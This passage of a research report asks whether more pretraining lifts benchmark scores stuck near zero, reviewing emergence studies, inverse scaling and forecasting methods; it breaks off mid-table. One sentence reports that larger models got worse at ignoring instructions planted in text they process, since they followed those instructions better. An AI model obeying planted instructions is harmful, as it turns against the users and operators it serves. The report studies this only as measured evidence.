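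More pretraining would therefore probably end a flat stretch caused by strict grading, if the partial-credit score keeps rising. Researchers can check this by regrading saved answers from a scaling ladder. On ProgramBench, for example, they can track the share of hidden tests that a program passes. A rising share would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee that the strict score will eventually rise, since even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

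### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Some flat stretches remain even with smooth metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks at regular intervals during training and plotted each score against the loss at that point. The results for all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time performed like a large model trained briefly when their losses were equal.

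On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, the arithmetic test GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each, every model scored at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, never got clearly above chance on these four tests. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on the four rose later because the tests are harder, since scores on the reading test RACE, which has a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start.

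Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with smooth metrics. The probability the models gave the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not real progress on the task. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all of its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. Both models ignore the question, so the better score doesn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. Only a score below 0.75 indicates ability, and the models reached that only after the loss had passed the threshold.

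This objection also applies to the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks where the jump had supposedly disappeared. They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, so the point is plausible but not certain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the later literature that well-chosen metrics reduce but do not eliminate the irregularities.

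A threshold in the loss leaves room for pretraining to help, because the score starts to rise once the loss is low enough. How much compute that takes depends heavily on where the threshold is. Take a model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, which is close to the largest known runs. The two sets of constants for Chinchilla's formula give these results:

| Position of the threshold | Extra compute, original constants | Extra compute, refitted constants |
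|---|---|---|
| 0.02 below the current loss | About 6 times | About 25 times |
| 0.05 below the current loss | About 300 times | Out of reach |

The last entry is out of reach because its threshold would lie below the irreducible loss. A difference of 0.03 in the threshold can therefore determine whether a benchmark score rises by 2030 or never rises.

Nobody can use the loss of 2.2 reported by Du and colleagues to locate the tipping point for other models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. They also warn that larger scales may not bring any new tipping points.

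The link between loss and ability holds only under certain conditions. According to Lourie and colleagues, models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Across unrelated models, the link is weak. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families and found a rank correlation of only 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement) between loss on general web text and scores on hard reasoning tests. These models differed in their post-training as well as their data.

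To identify a threshold, researchers need models of different sizes trained on the same data. If the models all start to score above chance at the same loss, the task probably has a threshold. But while every model still scores at chance, researchers can't distinguish a task with a threshold just ahead from one that pretraining will never solve.

### Too few test problems

A model can also make real progress that is too small to show on a short test. Suppose a model can solve 1% of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark is a random sample of them. The probability that the model solves none depends on the size of the sample:

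| Tasks in the benchmark | Probability of a zero |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 68 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A model that scores zero on 68 tasks, the number in FrontierMath Erdős, could still have a true success rate of up to 4.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 tasks, the limit is 1.5%. Large improvements can therefore go undetected. If one model's true success rate is 0.1% and its successor's is ten times higher, at 1%, there is still a 47% chance that both score zero on a 68-task test.

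Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems to measure very low accuracies more precisely. Every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance, including the smaller ones that had appeared to score zero.

On a short test, sampling noise can hide only the beginning of a rise, though. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 12% chance of solving none of 20 tasks, but a less than 0.1% chance of solving none of 68. Sampling noise therefore can't explain why a benchmark with hundreds of tasks stays at zero through several generations of models, unless the true rate is well under 1%. It also doesn't explain the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, enough to keep the standard error of a 25% score under half a percentage point.

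Additional pretraining is an expensive way to raise this kind of zero score. Testers can instead add tasks or run each task many times. Running every task a hundred times can reveal that a model succeeds about once in a hundred tries, but it does not make up for a narrow selection of tasks. Adding tasks is easy for arithmetic, where a computer can generate any number of problems, and hard for day-long office projects or open conjectures.

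### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why loss falls smoothly even if some abilities appear only at a certain loss. The paper supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. Some quanta help predict a large share of the training text, and others help only rarely. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger training runs also learn some of the rarer ones.

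Suppose the k-th quantum on the list helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/kᵅ⁺¹, where α is a positive constant. Suppose also that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. After the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is approximately:

L = a + c/nᵅ

Here a is the loss that would remain if the model had learned everything, and c is a constant. Like the scaling laws, the formula has a floor and a term that shrinks as a power law. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but each one affects so little of the text that the average loss looks smooth.

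Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up in training far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

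Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for open models from the Pythia family with up to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that this is because several quanta help to predict the same token. The simplest version of the theory also implies that the losses should fall into two clear groups, for learned and unlearned tokens, but they did not. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss depends on the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

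If the theory is even roughly right, a benchmark score can stay at zero because the model lacks a single skill. Schaeffer and colleagues, who call the theory a very interesting hypothesis, note that a task may require a combination of quanta. A task that needs ten skills then stays unsolved until the model learns the rarest one, and under strict grading the other nine add nothing to the score. This would also explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, because the loss indicates how far down the list of skills a model has got.

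The theory gives a rough idea of what scaling could add by 2030. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, or "quantum", so ten times more text lets it learn skills that are ten times rarer. In a balanced training run, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. Using 10 to about 320 times more compute would therefore let a model learn skills up to 3 to 18 times rarer than the rarest it learns today. Learning a skill a thousand times rarer would take a million times more compute. The shortage of text, which this calculation ignores, makes the outlook worse.

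Scaling alone would lift the score above zero if the missing skill were only slightly rarer in the training text than the skills the model already has. Adding text that uses the skill would be quicker, but it would not be scaling alone. Researchers can identify the missing skill by testing the parts of a task separately, or by measuring the loss only on the tokens where a given skill matters.

Researchers may also be able to detect improvement by looking inside the model. Windows on Theory describes an experiment with a network learning a problem similar to the subtasks above. Its error dropped abruptly, but its weights on the relevant digits had been changing more gradually. The researchers knew which weights to examine, which is rarely true of a large language model.

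### Abilities that text may not teach

In the quantization model, a skill that never helps predict the training text has a frequency of zero, so no amount of pretraining would teach it. It is unclear whether any near-zero benchmark depends on such a skill.

Michaud and colleagues argue that many kinds of computation produce text, so a model has to carry out those computations to predict it well. A model that continues "2534 + 7261 =" correctly has to do arithmetic, because memorising all sums of large numbers would be very inefficient. To predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists, it has to know a lot of physics. By the same reasoning, text written by people who plan projects and prove theorems could eventually teach a model to do these things too.

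Documents often give the result of work without showing how it was done. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and a legal memo doesn't describe how the lawyer searched through the files. A model could become very good at predicting such documents without learning to search or to recover from a dead end. Games without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, differ even more from ordinary text, because the player has to act and learn from what happens. But people do describe their failed attempts in forum threads and bug reports, and a model may be able to combine familiar skills in ways that no document shows. Theoretical arguments alone therefore don't settle whether scaling pretraining would raise these scores.

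A more direct test is to give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, as Patel and colleagues do. They reason that a model that can't yet solve a task may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when they appear in context. A combination of such measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for general loss.

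Applying this method to a scaling ladder could help distinguish slow learning from no learning. If larger base models keep getting better at predicting the crucial steps, pretraining is probably teaching something relevant. If those predictions stay the same over several orders of magnitude while the general loss falls, more text of the same kind is unlikely to help. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because predicting an expert's next step is easier than finding it. The model is given all the earlier steps, and they are usually correct.

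On the fixed-recipe reading, an ability that text doesn't teach could still appear after post-training, because reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that never occur in the training text. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A larger base model could make those first successes more frequent, so the same post-training would achieve more.

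## When has scaling produced sudden jumps?

Most of the evidence on sudden jumps comes from models that OpenAI, Google and others built between 2020 and 2022. These models are far weaker than today's, but they suit the question better because they came in families of base models that differed mainly in size, and researchers tested them by prompting, as the strict reading requires.

### Tasks that left the floor

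Wei and colleagues collected jumps from the work of several laboratories. These are four of them:

| Task | Model family | Largest model at the floor | First model above it | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two or three digits | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | Close to 0%, then well above |
| MMLU | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 25%, then 60.0% |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 25%, then 67.6% |
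| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 50%, then well above |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU and 50% on Word in Context, so the smaller models in the last three rows showed no ability.

The arithmetic test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Google's LaMDA models scored above zero on it only at about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times the compute GPT-3 needed, so arithmetic does not appear at one fixed amount of compute. GPT-3 could add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers only at its largest size, with 14 times the compute that three-digit numbers had required. Strict grading would produce this pattern of longer numbers requiring more compute.

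Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Their explanation was reasonable, but more scale proved to be enough. Google later trained PaLM, a family of models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters that also read text only from left to right, and the largest beat chance with about nine times the compute of the middle one.

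### How BIG-Bench measured jumps

The broadest record comes from BIG-Bench, which 450 authors assembled to challenge the models of the time. It measures steady improvement as "linearity" and sudden improvement as "breakthroughness". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to compare training runs.

Both measures start from the scores of a model family, ordered by size. The total change is the highest score minus the lowest, and it counts as negative if the highest score belongs to the smaller model. The steps are the differences between neighbouring models. Then:

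Linearity = total change / root mean square of the steps

Breakthroughness = total change / median size of the steps

A single large step raises the root mean square a lot but hardly affects the median. Two invented families of six models show the effect:

| Scores, smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 51 | 2.2 | 50 |

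Breakthroughness works badly for benchmarks where models score near zero. If most models score exactly zero, the median step is zero and the formula divides by zero. The measure also describes only jumps that have already happened and can't predict new ones.

*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-Bench, reports that tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation tended to improve gradually, while jumps were more typical of tasks with several steps or brittle grading. Wei and colleagues looked for a pattern using the task authors' keywords and found no clear one. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively few jumps, and multi-step tasks were often among those whose scores never rose. The type of task is therefore a poor guide to whether a score of zero will rise.

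### Tasks that stayed flat

Two of the authors of the 2022 catalogue also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by their scaling curves. Counting the tasks on their lists gives:

| What happened as models grew | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Left the floor with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Left the floor only with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Stayed at the floor in every model | 45 | 21% |
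| Other, such as noisy or falling scores | 40 | 19% |

The flat group includes sudoku, finding a checkmate in one move, multi-step arithmetic, mathematical induction and the puzzles of the original ARC-AGI benchmark. Eight of the 13 tasks that involved visual reasoning were flat, which is unsurprising for models trained on text.

Models still scored poorly on some tasks after leaving the floor. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) gives the largest PaLM model's scores on 21 tasks, most of them chosen because the two smaller models had stayed roughly flat. Among the tasks that left the floor only with PaLM, it scored 97.7% on a commonsense test and 92.3% on logical ordering. On hyperbaton, where the model chooses between two orders of adjectives, it scored 54.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although the task counts as a jump in the table above.

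The same work shows that a flat task may need a change of method instead of more scale. Google's researchers briefly continued PaLM's training with a different objective, using about 0.1% more compute. The score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% on navigate, a task about following directions that was flat in every model Wei and colleagues examined. But the score for logical order fell to 86.5%.

### Tasks that got worse with scale

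Some scores fall as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks with this property. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, after tests on models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP of training compute. They suggest four causes:

- Larger models may rely more on text they have memorised than on the prompt. In Memo Trap, a model has to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, and larger models more often gave the usual ending.
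- Models may imitate human mistakes in the training text, such as errors in logic.
- The task may resemble an easier one. In a test of negated questions, larger models tended to answer as if the word "not" were absent.
- The worked examples in the prompt may be correct but suggest the wrong rule.

Scores can fall without models losing an ability. On a logic task called Modus Tollens, the smaller models scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a small model could get full marks by favouring that word.

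In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As scale increased, scores on six tasks fell and then rose again. Scores rose throughout on one task and still got worse on the other four.

Their tentative explanation is that a small model guesses because it can do neither the real task nor an easier task that resembles it. A medium-sized model does the easier task instead, so it scores below chance. A large model recognises the real task, and its score recovers. If they are right, a score below chance can be a sign of progress, because the model has understood part of the question.

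The recovery was often weak. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Scores can also rise and then fall. In a test of whether models ignore instructions planted in the text they are processing, results improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then worsened, as larger models became better at following the planted instructions.

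On some tasks, prompting affected scores more than scale did. Larger PaLM models still scored worse on four tasks, but with one worked example in the prompt, scores on all four either fell and then rose with model size or stayed flat. One of these tasks was Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model must break a repeating pattern. Nearly all large models had scored zero on it. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the worked example, scores rose steadily with model size. The original prompt had hidden the larger models' ability to do at least part of this task.

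### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-4 succeeded on several tests that GPT-3 had failed. On Modus Tollens, the largest GPT-3 model scored near 0% and GPT-4 was almost perfect. GPT-4 also scored nearly perfectly on a set of algebra questions with misleading examples, and did well on a task about choosing useful new information. But it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

McKenzie and colleagues received these results privately for GPT-4 and for an early version fine-tuned with human feedback. Both did well on the same three tasks, so fine-tuning was probably not the cause. But they had no further details of either model and doubted whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as GPT-3. GPT-4's training data and design may have changed along with compute.

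A broader comparison uses the time horizon defined by METR, an evaluation organisation: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI reports that time horizons grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Pretraining compute grew proportionally much less in the second step, with GPT-5 using less than about 15 times as much as GPT-4 on the estimates given earlier. Time horizons must therefore depend heavily on other things, such as post-training, and the 36-fold gain can't all be due to scale.

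Epoch AI also compared benchmark scores between generations, and looked for tests on which the earlier model had struggled. This is a sensible way to capture how people perceived the progress, but it makes large gains more likely to show up. A fair estimate would include every test that GPT-3 failed, even those people no longer cared about when GPT-4 came out.

### How much of a jump comes from scale?

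Some jumps look sudden because researchers had few models to compare. The two Chinchilla models on either side of the MMLU jump differ 66-fold in compute, and the two Gopher models 43-fold. A steady rise of 21 to 23 points with each tenfold increase in compute would have produced the same results. Du and colleagues did find a flat stretch on MMLU, but the Chinchilla and Gopher models are too widely spaced to show how quickly the score climbed once that stretch ended.

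Spacing does not explain every case. The two GPT-3 models on either side of the arithmetic jump differ less than twofold in compute.

Differences between model families make it even harder to credit scale. On 14 of the 42 tasks where only PaLM beat chance, its 62-billion-parameter version already did so. That version used slightly less training compute than the largest GPT-3 model and about half as much as the largest LaMDA model, neither of which beat chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training text, with more code and more languages, or from splitting numbers into digits. On these tasks, a chart of successive models would show a jump that more compute did not cause.

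Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, give cleaner evidence because they all learned from the same text. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested partly trained versions of these models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Accuracy closely followed perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, regardless of model size. This agrees with Du and colleagues and suggests that jumps depend on how far the loss has fallen.

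### Can luck decide whether a model jumps?

Developers usually train only one model at each large scale. To study what repeated runs might show, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. The models were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and then tested on numbers with 40.

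At many sizes, some models learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped abruptly once successes outnumbered failures. A series with one model per size could therefore show a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match grading with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the split is not the kind of mirage that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Scale still mattered, because no single-layer model succeeded, however wide. But some models succeeded well before most runs of the same size did.

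Repeatedly pretraining a large language model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored about 25% or higher.

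The lower group had not learned the multiple-choice format, so much of this split reflects whether the models could use the format, not what they knew. The models also shared most of their original training. Nobody has shown that full pretraining runs of frontier models split this way.

Ordinary variation in scores is much smaller. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved versions of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and found that scores varied by only 1.7 percentage points. They also trained 20 such models with different starting values or data orders, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between saved versions also varied more between runs. Variation this small could not lift a score from under 2% to over 10%.

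If the split does occur in larger models, flat benchmark scores are weaker evidence that scaling won't help. If three models each had an independent 30% chance of learning a skill, all three would fail 34% of the time, and scaling would appear not to work on that benchmark. The training loss wouldn't reveal the split either. In the Qwen experiment, the losses from the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, while the MMLU results split.

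### How often did a flat score rise?

The BIG-Bench lists give a rough base rate for sudden jumps. After GPT-3 and LaMDA, 87 of the 210 tasks were still at the floor. PaLM lifted 42 of them (48%) off the floor, with about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3 model. That rate overstates the effect of scale, because the 14 tasks on which the middle PaLM model succeeded did not need more compute.

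Removing those 14 leaves a comparison within one model family. Of the 73 tasks at the floor for the middle PaLM model, 28 (38%) rose with the largest, which had 8.7 times the compute. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, without fine-tuning, so this is close to a test of the strict reading. With 73 tasks, the statistical uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way, or more if similar tasks tend to rise together.

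There is much less evidence about a second order of magnitude of scaling. If the next ninefold increase also lifted 38% of the remaining tasks, 62% of the original tasks would have risen after both increases. The true figure should be lower, because the remaining tasks are probably harder. The private GPT-4 results cover only five tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. GPT-4 used about 70 times GPT-3's compute and also differed in unknown ways. It did well on three of the tasks, had mixed results on one and did badly on one.

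The figure of 38% is also too high for the benchmarks that are near zero in 2026. The catalogue relied on judgments by eye of whether a score had risen substantially above chance, and hyperbaton shows how little such a rise could mean. Some tasks also had very few questions, one of them only 32. A typical BIG-Bench task consists of brief questions, whereas ProgramBench requires a whole program and FrontierMath Erdős requires a proof that no mathematician has found.

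The same increase in compute also lowers the loss less than it used to. By Hoffmann's formula, the step from the middle to the largest PaLM model reduced the loss by about 0.045, with either set of constants. A model near today's frontier would need somewhat more than a hundredfold increase in compute for the same reduction. If jumps depend on the loss, as the OPT results suggest, a rate of 38% would apply to roughly two further orders of magnitude of compute, not one. Developers will probably add between 1 and 2.5 orders of magnitude by 2030.

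## Can a rise be forecast while the score is still zero?

The BIG-Bench record shows roughly how often flat scores rise, but not which ones will. Several research groups have therefore looked for measurements that already improve in small models while the score is flat.

### How often does a trend hold?

Forecasting is hard even when scores are well above zero. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results for 46 tasks, including well-known tests such as HellaSwag and BoolQ. For each task, they asked whether the scores followed a simple formula:

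score = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here x measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of validation text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. If the formula holds, researchers can plot the score against the exponential term, get a straight line and extend it to larger models.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted closely. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve. The S-shaped curves matter most for near-zero benchmarks because they look flat until they start to rise. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and gave no numerical threshold for a close fit, so the 39% is approximate.

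Details of the experiment can also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, one research group's models improved steadily, while another's improved at some points and got worse at others. The two groups used different model designs and different numbers of answer options. In one study, BoolQ showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On CoQA, a question-answering test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured validation loss on web text or computer code.

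Poorly tuned small models may cause some of this irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not see even the scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

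Another approach is to forecast scores with a neural network instead of a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 9,504 score curves from 144 pretraining runs. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, it forecast the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future losses.

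But the network forecasts only the rest of a single run, which is at most a fivefold increase in compute, and it relies heavily on the scores so far. If those scores are all zero, its only other input is the losses on individual tokens. On MMLU, adding these losses reduced the error only from 2.1 to 2.0 points.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer forecast. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula uses the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

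−average(log pass rate) = α / Cᵏ

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that the average pass rate (a geometric average over the problems) is 1%, which makes the left side 4.6, and that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.7. The numbers are invented, but they show how a steady trend can produce an accelerating score:

| Compute | Left side of the formula | Average pass rate |
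|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 4% |
| 100 times | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 1.6 | 21% |

The formula doesn't work with a pass rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore fitted it only to problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

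The result is impressive because it spans a thousandfold increase in compute, which is probably more than developers will add by 2030. But the small models could already solve the problems in the forecast occasionally. The 15 problems that OpenAI left out are the closest match to a benchmark where models score near zero. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode. GPT-4 solved three and its predecessor GPT-3.5 solved none, but the report includes no forecast for these problems.

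### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to problems that small models almost never solve. In its method, PassUntil, a model keeps answering the same problem until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Sampling stops after about 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect success rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

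The estimates are rough when r is small. Suppose the true success rate on every problem is 0.1%. Stopping at the first success and averaging 1/K over many problems would give about 0.7%, because a few lucky early successes pull the average up. Waiting for two successes would reduce the average to about 0.2%.

The method also works only on tasks where guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, random guessing produces a correct answer within a few attempts.

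Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a formula like OpenAI's to each problem separately, using the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and then forecast the largest model's results. For problems with too few successes, they also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

| Task | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
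| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The paper's best-known result, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. The Emoji Movie forecast was 19% too high. Still, the results show that researchers can measure and extend a trend while a model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts.

However, the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times the training compute. It still scored under 1% on Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, so the forecasts for those two tasks were not forecasts of a rise.

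Some tasks also improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five, the rate of improvement increased with model size, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues suggest that this acceleration occurs because a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and one that improves faster with scale eventually takes over. They describe their own evidence for this as superficial. Long chains of steps do not explain the acceleration. They prove that if success on each step follows the formula, improvement on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits performance.

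### Fine-tuning small models to bring the rise forward

Researchers can also train small models on the task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe a score that starts flat and then rises with this formula:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls to E, and then rises at a speed set by A. The aim is to estimate E using only models whose loss is still above E.

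Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of the task raises E, so weaker models start to score above the floor. The more examples they used, the further E moved. This leads to a forecast in three steps:

1. Fine-tune several small models on different numbers of examples, D, and measure their scores.
2. Fit a curve for how E depends on D. Snell and colleagues use E = k × (log D)ᵅ + c, where k, α and c are constants.
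3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to score above the floor without fine-tuning.

The tests used partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of base models, on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the rise.

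An error of 0.1 in loss would be large for a frontier model because, by the earlier estimates, even a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would lower its loss by only 0.026 to 0.043. Losses measured on different text are not strictly comparable, but with a forecast this imprecise, we could not tell whether scores would rise in the next generation of models or far beyond 2030.

The method also fails if the small models still score zero after fine-tuning, and it needs training examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on a separate set.

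Their results are also evidence that more pretraining can help on the fixed-recipe reading even where it does not on the strict reading. On MMLU and GSM8K, models that scored at the floor when prompted scored above it after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models with lower pretraining loss scored higher.

### Measuring how well a model follows a solution

Patel and colleagues calculate what they call proxy metrics from a model's predictions of a worked solution, so they don't need any successful attempts. They get 80 metrics by combining ten statistics, such as whether the correct token is among the model's top five choices, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones.

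No single metric worked best everywhere. On benchmarks that had not been used to select the metrics, the best single metric had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the models' scores. A combination of three metrics reached 0.78, close to the best method's 0.81. Researchers therefore need other benchmarks with informative scores to choose a good combination.

Patel and colleagues also used the metrics to forecast how OLMo-3-7B, an open model, would score on ten multiple-choice tests. From the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from compute.

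These tests are much easier than the near-zero benchmarks. For six hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues showed that the metrics followed a smooth trend over a fourfold increase in training, but they did not forecast the scores. All of these results come from one model at one size, and they say it is unknown whether the trends hold across sizes.

A simpler measure of this kind did poorly on models scoring close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models by their loss on worked solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult questions. The models scored between 1.7% and 3.0%, and the ranking was slightly worse than chance. The measure did somewhat better on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Patel and colleagues' combinations might do better still, but a low loss on a solution doesn't always mean a model is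 closer to finding one.

The true order of such weak models may not be well defined. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked models on HLE by average accuracy and by pass@k, and with 50 attempts per question, the two rankings hardly agreed.

### Making the benchmark easier with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues' own method is to help the model with each problem and measure how the score depends on the amount of help. The hint level H is zero on the original benchmark and grows as the hints get stronger. They tried three kinds of hint:

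- With truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- With masking, the prompt includes the whole solution, but a mask replaces randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words.
- With logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps to choose each token. Every model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The method adds H times the teacher's logit to the logit of the model being tested, so the teacher has more influence as H grows.

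For the first two kinds, van Adrichem and colleagues remove the final answer from the solution so that the model can't simply copy it.

They found that a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. In the following invented example, each additional quarter of a solution is worth a tenfold increase in compute:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
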